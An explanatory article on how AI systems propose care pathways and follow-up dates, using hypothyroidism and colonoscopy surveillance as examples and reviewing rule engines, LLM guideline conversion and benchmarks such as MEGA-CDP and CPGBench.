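# AI proposals for standard care pathways and follow-up appointments: how they are made, checked and overridden

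## What a care pathway is and where AI enters it

A care pathway is a plan of care for a defined group of patients, such as people with an underactive thyroid or people recovering from a hip fracture. It sets out the steps in order, the decisions between them, and the deadline for each step. Hospitals and clinics build pathways from clinical practice guidelines, which are published, evidence-based recommendations for managing a condition. Traditionally, a clinician picks the pathway and decides when to see the patient again, and a clerk makes the booking. AI systems now do part of this work. They read the patient's record, put forward a pathway, work out the date of the next test or visit, and send the bookings and reminders. A proposal is anything a system puts forward that nobody has yet approved. A clinician overrides a proposal by rejecting it or replacing it with a different plan.

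### From guideline to appointment

Underactive thyroid, or hypothyroidism, is a convenient example because the whole care plan fits on a page. The thyroid gland produces too little hormone, so the patient takes a replacement called levothyroxine, usually for life. A blood test checks the dose by measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to make the thyroid produce hormone. TSH is generally high when the blood contains too little thyroid hormone and low when it contains too much.

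A care pathway starts from a guideline, which the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines as a set of statements with recommendations meant to optimise patient care. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes these guidelines. For adults under 65 with primary hypothyroidism and no history of cardiovascular disease, NICE's *Thyroid disease* (2019) advises doctors to consider a starting dose of 1.6 micrograms of levothyroxine per kilogram of body weight a day, rounded to the nearest 25 micrograms. Older adults, and anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, start at 25 to 50 micrograms a day, and the dose is increased gradually. Doctors should then consider measuring TSH every three months until it is stable (two similar results within the normal range three months apart), and once a year after that. NICE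 reviewed the guideline in October 2025 and decided not to change its recommendations on managing primary hypothyroidism.

A care pathway specifies what those recommendations leave open, such as who takes the blood in a particular clinic and who reads the result. The Cochrane review *Clinical pathways for secondary care and the effects on professional practice* (Rotter, Kinsman and colleagues, 2025) counts a plan as a pathway if it meets four conditions: it is a structured plan for staff of several professions; it translates guidelines or evidence into local structures; it details the steps, with time frames or criteria for moving on; and it aims to standardise care for a specific population. The European Pathway Association's definition, in *About care pathways*, also requires staff to document and evaluate variances, the cases where care departed from the plan.

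Next the clinic turns the pathway into orders. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* describes order sets, which group the orders for one management issue on one screen so that a doctor doesn't have to search for each separately. For the thyroid patient, the set might hold the prescription, the three-month blood test and the recall. However, *The Effect of Implementation of Guideline Order Bundles* reports that clinicians in the researchers' own health system used many guideline-based sets in fewer than half of the eligible encounters.

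Appointments come last, and their dates depend on test results. Suppose a 50-year-old patient weighs 60 kilograms and has a healthy heart. The formula gives 96 micrograms, so the doctor starts treatment at 100 micrograms in January and orders a TSH test for April. If the April result is in range and the July result is similar, the next test is in July of the following year. If the April result is high, the doctor may raise the dose, or may hold off because NICE warns that TSH can take up to six months to settle in people who went untreated for a long time. Either way, the patient still needs two similar results in range before moving to yearly tests. The first yearly test therefore can't be scheduled in January, and a system that sets dates has to keep the rule and apply it again whenever a result arrives.

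The dates also depend on which guideline the clinic follows. The 2012 American guideline, which *A minimum of two years of undertreated primary hypothyroidism* quotes, recommends a TSH test four to eight weeks after treatment starts or the dose changes, then one after six months, then one every 12 months. The January patient would then return in February or March. Specialists also differ on how often to recheck stable patients. In a survey of almost 900 endocrinologists that the same paper cites, 55.5% did so every six months and 34% every 12.

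### Why hospitals standardise

One reason is that patients with the same condition get different care without good cause. John Wennberg, who studied the problem in the United States for four decades, called this unwarranted variation. *Variation literature review on methods for influencing practice* (2014), from New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission, gives his definition as variation that illness, medical evidence and patient preference cannot explain. Patient preference is important because, of two people with the same arthritic knee, one may choose physiotherapy and the other surgery. *Clinical variation*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, treats that difference as a problem only if, for example, one of them was not offered the choice.

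*Effectiveness of interventions to reduce ordering of thyroid function tests* describes an audit in the South West of England that found a sixfold difference between general practices in how often they requested the tests. Differences in deprivation and hypothyroidism prevalence accounted for only about 24% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation may be justified, but patients' preferences seem unlikely to explain much of it.

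The other reason is omission. In *Adverse events near misses and errors*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates errors of commission (doing something wrong) from errors of omission (failing to do the right thing). For *Sins of omission* (2005), trained physicians read the full records of 621 patients in 12 health care systems run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They reported at least one error over 13 months for 82% of the patients, and an average of 4.7 errors per patient. The paper concludes in its subtitle that "getting too little medical care may be the greatest threat to patient safety". In *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare*, Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook (2020) estimate that about 60% of care follows guidelines, some 30% is wasteful or of low value, and 10% is harmful. They argue that these proportions have held for three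 decades.

Pathways seem to help, within limits. Rotter and colleagues reviewed 58 studies with 24,841 patients, and combined results only where the studies were similar enough. Where hospitals introduced a pathway on its own, 10% of patients had complications in hospital, compared with 17% under usual care (11 randomised trials), and stays were about 1.1 days shorter (21 trials). The reviewers rate both findings as moderately certain. They could not tell whether pathways reduce deaths, and they judged the risk of bias high overall, partly because staff and patients knew who was on a pathway. Gains are clearest where compliance with standards was poor beforehand. Most of the studies took place on hospital wards, in emergency departments or in intensive care, so they provide little evidence about outpatient follow-up such as thyroid follow-up. Braithwaite and colleagues are more sceptical,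 and think top-down standardisation has already proved insufficient because health care keeps adapting around it.

### What a pathway leaves out

A pathway is written for a group of patients, and each patient differs from that group in some way. NICE's thyroid guideline does not cover pregnancy, so a woman who becomes pregnant needs a different plan from that day, whether or not the pregnancy is in her record. NICE also tells doctors to ask people with suspected thyroid disease about biotin, a vitamin in over-the-counter supplements, because high doses can make the test results wrong. Software that reads only prescriptions and laboratory values will miss these supplements.

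A patient's other illnesses complicate care further. In *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025) examined 2,509 recommendations from 18 Canadian guidelines. Of these recommendations, 72% dealt with a single disease and 66% gave no information on health outcomes. A doctor would want that information when a patient may not have time for, or tolerate, everything that two guidelines recommend.

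The right care plan can also depend on the patient's life outside the clinic. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, sent actors to doctors as patients, without telling the doctors which visits were staged. The doctors made error-free plans in 73% of the simple visits, but in only 22% of those where the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances, and 9% where there was a medical complication as well. No AI took part, so this is a weakness of ordinary medicine, but software can inherit it and may well make it worse, because patient records often omit these circumstances. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* notes that clinicians often do not assess how well a patient manages daily life, and often do not record it when they do. Its example is a diabetic patient whose blood sugar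 rises because their caregiver has fallen ill. A system that had only the glucose readings could reasonably propose more medication.

A missed interval is not always a mistake. Patients taking lithium, a psychiatric drug, need regular blood tests, and *Serum lithium test requesting across three UK regions* found a large number of tests at intervals outside the guidance. The paper notes that some of these will have been appropriate, as when a patient could not attend on the due date and came shortly before or after it. As a general principle, NICE's thyroid guideline states that its recommendations are not mandatory and do not override a professional's responsibility to decide what suits the individual.

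### The chain of tasks

The work runs from the first proposal to long-term monitoring of the system, and a person has something to do at every stage. The thyroid patient is again the example.

| Link | What the AI system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a pathway | Finds the abnormal results in the record and puts forward the hypothyroidism pathway with a starting dose | Confirms the diagnosis; asks about pregnancy, heart disease and supplements |
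| Set a date | Applies the interval rule to the latest result | Shortens or lengthens the interval for reasons outside the rule |
| Find missed follow-up | Searches for patients on levothyroxine with no TSH result in the past year | Decides who still needs the test and makes sure it happens |
| Book and remind | Offers a slot, sends the message, rebooks after a cancellation | Reaches the patients who do not reply |
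| Check | Displays the facts and the recommendation behind the proposal | Compares them with the record and the patient |
| Accept or override | Logs the decision and places the approved orders | Approves, changes or rejects the proposal and gives a reason |
| Monitor | Counts proposals, overrides and completed visits | Samples records, including ones the system never flagged, and switches it off if need be |

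Some of this doesn't need sophisticated AI. A rule engine is software that applies fixed written rules, so the same facts always give the same answer. It can produce the thyroid dates if the record holds a coded diagnosis, the prescriptions and the TSH results, and someone has written the guideline in a form a computer can read. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, is more useful when the facts are in letters and free-text notes. Both count as clinical decision support if they give a clinician advice about a specific patient at the time of a decision.

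An early mistake can affect every later step. If someone enters hypothyroidism in the wrong patient's record, the system can calculate every date correctly and send every reminder on time, for years, to a person who does not have the disease. Whoever checks a proposal therefore has to check the facts behind it and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

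### Three levels of authority

How much the person's part matters depends on what happens if the person does nothing. *CPT Appendix S*, a classification of medical AI that the American Medical Association (AMA) revised in May 2026, distinguishes these cases. It is used mainly to word the codes under which American doctors report their services. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

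At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations, such as a TSH test in April. A clinician has to implement or reject each one. If the clinician never opens the message, the test isn't done.

One level up, the system acts unless someone stops it. The software sends notice that it will order the test, for example through an alert, and allows a reasonable opportunity to cancel. If no one reads the message, the test goes ahead.

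At the highest level, the system orders the test and manages the recalls on its own until a clinician intervenes. The AMA still expects a doctor to oversee the results, typically across many actions rather than one at a time.

The AMA calls all three levels "autonomous", even the one at which software can only recommend, so the word on a product's label is a poor guide to who decides. A single product can also work at different levels for different tasks. A clinic might reasonably let software send reminders on its own but require a doctor to approve every change of dose.

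But the levels describe only what happens to a recommendation after the system has produced one. If a system at the lowest level wrongly classifies a patient as needing no follow-up and displays nothing, the clinician has nothing to accept or reject, and the system has in effect acted alone for that patient.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

A wrong reminder is an error of commission, and patients tend to notice it. For example, a patient who had a blood test at a hospital last week gets a text message saying the test is overdue and rings the clinic, where a clerk corrects the record. At worst, the patient has an unnecessary test.

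A wrong "no follow-up needed" is an error of omission, so there is no message or missed appointment to alert anyone. The thyroid patient may have no warning symptoms either. NICE notes that people can feel well when their results are outside the normal range, and that symptoms can lag weeks or months behind a change in treatment. *Is annual surveillance of all treated hypothyroid patients necessary?* points out that too high a dose is linked to a greater risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and to bone loss in women after the menopause. Unsuitable doses are common enough for this to matter. In *Evaluating the Link Between Thyroid Function Test Results and Levothyroxine Dose*, Heald, Premawardhana and colleagues (2025) studied long-treated patients in Greater Manchester and found only 43.8% of their TSH results within the normal range, against 90.3% in people not on the drug.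 They think part of the gap arises because the drug does not restore the natural balance of hormones, so better follow-up would not close all of it.

### Precision, recall, accuracy and F1

Four measures describe how often a system makes each kind of error. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients on levothyroxine, 50 of whom have missed their yearly test, and a system searches the records for those 50.

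| | Test truly missed | Test not missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| System does not flag the patient | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right: 970 of 1,000, or 97%.
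- F1 combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 73%.

Accuracy gives the highest score of these measures but is the least useful. A system that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate in this clinic and find none of the 50 patients. F1 doesn't reward such a system, but it treats a false alarm and a missed patient as equally bad, which few clinicians would accept. Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only 5 patients in 1,000 had missed the test, the clinic's system, with the same recall and rate of false alarms, would flag about 25 people. Only about 4 of them would have missed the test, so precision would fall to 16%.

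Recall is harder to measure than precision. Staff work through the 60 flagged patients anyway and soon learn which 20 were false alarms, but the 10 missed patients are among 940 whom nobody has a reason to look at. A reviewer who pulled 100 of those 940 records at random would find one missed patient on average, and about a third of the time would find none.

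## How an AI system produces a pathway proposal

To propose a pathway, a system needs facts about the patient and a basis for deciding what to do for similar patients. That basis can be a guideline that people have rewritten as computer code, a pattern in the records of earlier patients, or the text of a guideline, which an LLM reads alongside the patient's record. In some newer systems, an LLM extracts the facts from the record, and fixed rules then pick the pathway. The methods fail in different ways, so a clinician who knows how a system arrived at a proposal also knows roughly where to look for a mistake.

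### Guidelines written as rules

The oldest method turns the guideline into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a recommendation. A tree for the starting dose of levothyroxine could have three questions: does the patient have primary hypothyroidism, are they under 65, and do they have a history of cardiovascular disease? The answers yes, yes and no lead to 1.6 micrograms per kilogram. A rule engine that follows this tree can also print the three answers that led to the dose.

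*MedGuideX* (2026) describes one way to convert a guideline into computer programs. Software splits the guideline into passages that each hold at least one complete recommendation. An LLM extracts the patients concerned, the condition, the action and any exceptions, and the researchers discard recommendations that name no concrete action or don't fit an "if this, then that" form. The rest become decision trees. A second LLM step checks the trees for unclear conditions, branches that lead nowhere and claims that the guideline doesn't support. Each tree that passes becomes a short program, and a test on sample inputs confirms that the program gives the same results as the tree.

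Hospitals that want to share such rules need a common language. The standard one is Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from Health Level Seven, an organisation that sets formats for exchanging health data. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), every CQL rule has a version people can read and a version computers can run, and American national quality programmes use the language widely. An analyst working on the thyroid pathway would define "takes levothyroxine" and "latest TSH result" once, using the codes in the record, then combine them into rules.

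CQL can check whether a patient meets a criterion, but a pathway also needs actions and timings. These go in a PlanDefinition, a format within FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), Health Level Seven's standard for health records. A PlanDefinition lists actions, such as a TSH test, each with the criterion that triggers it and its timing, such as three months after the first prescription. Software applies the plan to a patient's record and produces dated draft orders, which a clinician can approve or reject.

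The translation takes the most work because experts have to turn ambiguous wording into strict logic and standard codes. The paper on conflicting recommendations calls this a labour-intensive bottleneck. A phrase like "increase the dose gradually" has to become a number of micrograms and a number of weeks, and the guideline may not specify either.

LLMs can now draft the rules. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them (a patient has a symptom, a doctor offers a scan), and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original sentence. The model rarely invented content, but it usually erred by leaving out a detail, such as the word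 "urgent" or the disease to look for during surveillance. It also made errors with sequences of steps. For example, one recommendation was to offer a particular CT scan before draining the bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. Accuracy was only about 55% on the lung cancer guideline, where the sentences vary more in form.

The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written cases. Precision was 89% and recall 77%, so on average almost a quarter of the recommendations that should have appeared did not. Most of the errors came from facts that the LLM missed or added when it read the case, rather than from the rules. The 20 cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so about a third were not tested.

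A rule engine needs a way to handle facts that nobody recorded. The programming language that Gupta and colleagues used treats anything absent from the record as false. One of their example rules applies to people with pancreatic abnormalities and no jaundice. If a doctor saw jaundice but didn't record it, the engine follows the branch for patients without it. The thyroid tree has the same problem. If a patient's heart disease appears only in a letter from another hospital, the engine would propose the full starting dose. A safer system would distinguish "no" from "unknown" and ask for the missing information.

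Decision-support rules also go out of date. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, suggest that LLMs could turn updated recommendations into new rules and flag old ones that conflict with new evidence. However, in the study they were commenting on, GPT-4 rewrote 20 NHS guidelines on injectable medicines in plainer language, and at least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections. Nelson and Wright expect newer set-ups, in which one model edits and another checks, to preserve more of the content, but they still consider clinical oversight essential.

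### Pathways learned from past records

Software can also work out what clinicians usually do, without using the guideline. Process mining does this from an event log, in which each line gives a patient, an event and a time. The software puts each patient's events in order, counts how often one event directly follows another, and draws the common sequences as a flow chart. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients who start levothyroxine have a TSH test within four months, while the other 300 have none until they come back with a new complaint. The chart shows both routes with the number of patients on each. A clinic manager would want to know about the second route, but the log doesn't mark it as a mistake.

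An order recommender works on one decision at a time. OrderRex, from Stanford University, uses a method from online shops, as the title of Atlas of Science's *orderrex doctors who ordered this also ordered* suggests. It learns from past records which orders tend to go together. When a doctor enters the first few items for a new patient, it ranks the orders that usually come next for similar patients, which is more useful than a general list of popular orders. *ClinicNet*, a similar system, also points doctors to existing order sets that they tend to overlook.

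These systems predict doctors' orders better than hand-written order sets. In *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models*, existing order sets had a precision of 16% and a recall of 35% for the orders that doctors placed within 24 hours. Software that summarised each patient's data as a mix of up to 32 themes, such as pneumonia or critical care, reached 24% and 47%. But these scores measure agreement with what doctors did, so if doctors forgot a test that the patient needed, software that also leaves it out scores higher than software that proposes it.

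Common practice can differ considerably from good practice. Most of the endocrinologists in the survey described earlier rechecked stable thyroid patients twice as often as the guidelines advise. A recommender trained on those doctors' records would propose the shorter interval, score well for accuracy, and help keep the habit going. Atlas of Science calls this the key concern about OrderRex's results.

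A model can also predict well by repeating what doctors already suspect. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data. When the data included charges from the first day, the models predicted death in hospital nearly as well as models that had the full record. They scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Charges show what the doctors ordered, so much of the prediction may come from the doctors' worry about the patient.

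Doctors seem to like the suggestions. *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) had 43 physicians enter orders for simulated cases and randomised whether OrderRex was available. A summary from Stanford Health Care reports that the physicians used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where they could, and that about 95% of them thought it would be useful in their work. OrderRex was more convenient than manual search, but the orders were about as appropriate with it as without it, so the trial gives no sign that it improved care.

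Asking experts what the patient should have had is a better test of a proposal than checking what doctors usually order. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* first compared its software's top four suggestions with the tests that patients actually had at their first endocrine visit. It then asked the paediatric endocrinologists at Stanford Children's Health whether the suggestions were appropriate, using abnormal thyroid results as one of three examples. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* had three physicians rate changes to order sets that LLMs had suggested, but it still checked whether doctors already ordered each added item often.

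### An LLM with the guideline text

An LLM can work directly from the guideline text. The software puts the guideline and the patient's record into the prompt, and the model writes out the steps and a recommendation. If the guideline is too long, a search first retrieves the relevant passages. The model can also read letters and free-text notes. When a guideline changes, the hospital only has to replace the document. The typical failure is a well-written plan that follows the wrong branch of the guideline. The model may skip a question or misapply an exception, and running the same prompt again may produce a different answer.

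*Using Large Language Models to Retrieve Critical Data from Clinical Processes* (2024) describes an early test from the Mayo Clinic that is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers gave LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023, the clinic's own pathways as graphs, with questions and recommendations as nodes and the links between them as edges. On average, the output matched 91% of the nodes and 92% of the edges. Those figures measure how well the model reproduced a pathway it had been given, and are little evidence of whether it would choose the right branch for a patient. According to the paper, the idea appealed to the clinic because a complex pathway could take up to seven months to write, and the model drafted one for type 2 diabetes in a few minutes.

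*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a much larger test, MEGA-CDP, which measures both whether a model follows the guideline's route and whether it reaches the right conclusion. The researchers collected 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines published between 2020 and 2025 and used GPT-5.2 to turn each one into a tree of yes-or-no questions about the patient. They then listed all 42,353 routes through the trees and had an LLM write a fictional case for each. The test set has 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines. A typical route has six questions, and the longest has 31.

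The researchers tested 16 models in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model received the guideline and the whole case, then wrote its steps and conclusion. In the multi-turn setting, the model received the guideline and the purpose of the consultation, and had to ask a simulated patient yes-or-no questions, one at a time, until it could reach a conclusion.

### Measuring how far a model strays from the route

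MEGA-CDP scores the model's route by its pathway consistency cost (PCC). A second LLM, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every step of the reference route with every step the model took and marks each pair from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same decision). The researchers average the marks over five runs, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and subtract them from 1, so a perfect match scores 0.

A method called dynamic time warping then pairs up the two lists. It starts with the two first steps and ends with the two last ones. Every step needs at least one partner and may have several, but the pairing can never go backwards. Of all the pairings that obey these rules, the method picks the one with the lowest total cost. PCC is that total divided by the number of pairs:

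PCC = (cost of pair 1 + cost of pair 2 + … + cost of pair K) ÷ K

In an invented example, the reference route for a thyroid patient has three steps (R1 to R3) and the model's route has four (P1 to P4). The model's route adds a question about biotin, a supplement that can distort the blood test, and replaces the age cut-off of 65 with the vague term "elderly". The table gives the penalty for each possible pairing of a reference step with a model step.

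| | P1: High TSH? | P2: Takes biotin? | P3: Elderly? | P4: Heart disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: High TSH? | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| R2: Under 65? | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| R3: Cardiovascular history? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairing with the lowest total penalty matches R1 with both P1 and P2, R2 with P3, and R3 with P4. The penalties add up to 0 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 1, and dividing by the four pairs gives a PCC of 25%. Most of the penalty comes from the biotin question, which a careful doctor might well ask.

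Now suppose the model asks about heart disease before age. Pairs can't cross, so R2 has to pair with the biotin question, which adds 1, and R3 pairs first with heart disease (0) and then with age (1). The total is 2 and PCC rises to 50%. The patient gets the same dose, and the order of those two questions makes no medical difference. PCC measures how closely the model follows the written route, so a harmless deviation can raise it as much as a dangerous one.

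### Results when the model has to ask

The table shows six of the 16 models. A lower PCC is better.

| Model | Correct outcome, whole case given | PCC, whole case given | Correct outcome, had to ask | PCC, had to ask | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 63.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% | 74.8% |
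| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 66.7% | 42.4% | 35.1% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 57.6% | 46.6% | 4.1% | 91.7% | 24.1% |

When given the whole case, GPT-5.4 followed the route most closely but reached the right conclusion less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B. A clinician therefore can't infer good reasoning from a correct answer, or a correct answer from good reasoning. Medical training gave the models no consistent advantage. In two pairs of Qwen3 models, the version that reasons at length before answering strayed further from the route than the version that doesn't.

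Every model did worse when it had to ask for the facts, and the average fall in correct outcomes was 40.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.4% to 45.4%. Trouble with the dialogue format explains almost none of this, since the model completed 99.2% of its dialogues. (GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8%, so format explains part of its fall.)

The more likely reason is that a written case shows which facts matter, because the prompt for writing the cases called for every fact on the route and nothing else. A model that has to ask for the facts must find the next relevant question in a long guideline, and one wrong turn can prevent it from reaching the right conclusion. It also has to recognise when it has asked enough. Chen and colleagues show a dialogue in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion even though it left out, reversed and added questions.

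The simulated patient probably made the task harder than necessary. It could answer only "yes" or "no", and it was told to assume a plausible answer if the case didn't mention something. An invented answer can lead a model away from the reference conclusion even if the model makes no error. Real records also have gaps, but they contain numbers and sentences, and a real doctor can answer "I don't know, let me check".

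### Synthetic cases and an LLM judge

GPT-5.2 built the trees used as the answer key, so if it misread a guideline, a model that read it correctly would lose marks. Chen and colleagues checked the material from 500 guidelines, partly with an LLM and partly by hand, and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the routes and 1% of the cases. This is reassuring about obvious contradictions, but perhaps less so about subtle misreadings. The cases are also tidier than real records.

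Each route through a tree produces one case, so a rare exception counts as much in the percentages as the branch that most patients follow. A model that is right in 75% of cases could therefore be right for far more or far fewer than 75% of a clinic's patients. The researchers compared the models only with one another, so the results don't show how a doctor would have scored on the same cases.

PCC scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 is given the whole case, its PCC is 28% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, 18% with Qwen3-8B, and 63% with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. GPT-5.4 comes first with all three, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. Human judgement also supports the ranking. Two people each looked at 200 pairs of routes and chose the one closer to the reference. PCC agreed with them 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each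 other.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

The models in MEGA-CDP were given the guideline, but people often describe a problem to a model and expect it to know the guideline already. Tan, Dai and colleagues tested whether models do in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (March 2026), using a benchmark called CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had an LLM write a conversation between a doctor and a patient around each one. In the first task, the model read the whole conversation and had to identify any recommendation in it. In the second, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the doctor gave the advice, and the model had to reply in the doctor's place.

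The eight models recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but applied only 21.8% to 63.18%, with GPT-5 scoring highest on application. GPT-5 gave the correct title of the source guideline 29.7% of the time, and no other model reached 14%. The researchers also looked at 6,632 recommendations where a delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 recognised 86.9% of these, compared with 79.5% overall, and applied 61.3%, compared with 63.18% overall.

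Part of the gap comes from the design. A conversation that already contains the advice reveals the answer, while an open reply can be medically sound and still miss the one recommendation on the marking sheet, for instance because the model sensibly asks another question first. The judge, GPT-4o, was also inconsistent in borderline cases. It rejected 57% of the replies that human raters had given half marks, yet it accepted a passing mention of immunotherapy where the guideline recommended a specific drug. Marking errors are still unlikely to explain the whole gap, which appears in every model and every medical specialty.

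The models in CPGBench came out between April 2024 and August 2025, and newer ones are now in use. By October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues were using GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write guideline rules (*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, 2026). The 63% result is for GPT-5 and may well understate what current models can do. Nelson and Wright point out that clinical research takes years, while models change within months. A hospital choosing a product should look for later scores and for results from the exact model the product uses.

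### An LLM reads and rules decide

Lu and colleagues wrote those rules for a hybrid system called MedDEx. An LLM reads the record and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. A rule engine calculates anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of the cancer, and then goes through the decision tree. The LLM then writes up the plan, choosing only among the options that the rules have left open. The next section describes another hybrid, an NHS system for setting colonoscopy dates.

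On MEGA-CDP's 7,458 test cases, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 83.2 out of 100 for its conclusions when it did everything itself, and 96.3 when the rules made the decision. These are graded scores, so they aren't comparable with the percentages of correct outcomes above. A system in which several copies of Qwen3-8B debated each case scored lower, at 77.2, and needed about nine times as many model calls as MedDEx.

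However, the hybrid's 96.3 is inflated because the researchers compiled its rules from the same trees that had produced the cases. The engine was therefore bound to do well whenever the LLM filled in the form correctly. A hospital would first have to write the trees itself, and they would contain the kinds of error that Gupta and colleagues found.

Tests on 1,000 real lung cancer records provide stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues gave an LLM and the rule engine the same facts about each patient, including the correct stage, and compared the treatment scenario each chose with the treating doctor's choice. The rule engine agreed with the doctor in 79.9% of cases. The LLM agreed in 38.3% when it had only a list of scenarios, and in 59.5% when it also had the exact wording of the rules for choosing between them. Telling it to reason step by step did not help (58.3%), and giving it nine worked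 examples reduced agreement to 35.4%. All the models in the study were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest current models might follow written rules more closely.

Rules can't make up for errors in reading the record. In a test that started from the record, MedDEx's choice of scenario agreed with the doctor's in 67.0% of cases. When the same rule engine received a free-text summary and the LLM's guess at the stage, agreement fell to 24.7%. Even the full system got the exact stage right in at most 31.9% of cases. The LLM can enter "unknown" for a few items, such as the tumour's genetic mutations, but default values fill other gaps and can be mistaken for recorded facts.

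The form does make errors easier to find. One patient had a small lung tumour that a surgeon had removed, cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes, and a mutation that the drug osimertinib targets. MedDEx recorded all three facts and proposed osimertinib for at least three years, as the doctor had. Another system, LCAgent, missed the affected lymph node and gave the cancer too low a stage. It still proposed osimertinib, so a clinician who read only the final plan could easily have overlooked the error.

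## Working out the follow-up date: the example of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps can turn into cancer over many years, and people who have had one may grow more. Some patients therefore need another colonoscopy, and the time until then is called the surveillance interval. An interval that is too long gives a cancer time to develop, while one that is too short exposes the patient to a small risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel for little benefit and takes a slot that someone else needs. British hospitals carry out about half a million colonoscopies a year, roughly 15% of them for polyp surveillance.

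The follow-up date for a colonoscopy is harder to set than that of a yearly thyroid test because it depends on two reports. The endoscopist, who performs the colonoscopy, reports the number, size and position of the polyps on the day. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope and reports the type of each polyp. Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology Reports*, cite British studies in which compliance with the current rules ranged from 66% to 87%. A common reason for a wrong date is that nobody updates the interval after the pathology result arrives.

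### The British rules

The British Society of Gastroenterology (BSG) and two partner organisations wrote the guideline that British hospitals use, and BSG (2020) summarises its main criteria. NICE's *Colorectal cancer prevention* (2011) has linked to that guideline since September 2022, in place of NICE's own advice on adenomas. The rules depend on three definitions:

- A premalignant polyp is an adenoma or a serrated polyp (one with a saw-toothed pattern under the microscope). Hyperplastic polyps, a type of serrated polyp, don't count if they are in the rectum and measure 5 mm or less.
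- An advanced polyp is an adenoma that measures at least 10 mm or contains high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells), or a serrated polyp that measures at least 10 mm or contains dysplasia of any grade.
- A high-risk patient has at least two premalignant polyps, including at least one advanced polyp, or has five or more premalignant polyps of any kind.

Large polyps without a stalk have their own follow-up rules, because a doctor often has to remove them in pieces and may leave some tissue behind. The patient then needs a site check, which is a repeat examination of the place where the polyp was.

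| Findings | Next step |
|---|---|
| High-risk patient | One colonoscopy after 3 years |
| Polyp of 20 mm or more without a stalk, removed in pieces | Site checks at 2–6 months and at 18 months, then a colonoscopy after 3 years |
| Polyp of 20 mm or more without a stalk, removed whole with clear margins | Colonoscopy after 3 years |
| Polyp of 10–19 mm without a stalk, or a smaller one with worrying dysplasia, where the pathologist can't tell whether removal was complete | Consider a site check at 2–6 months, then apply the high-risk criteria |
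| None of these | No surveillance, only the national screening programme; for people younger than about 40, consider a colonoscopy after 5 or 10 years |

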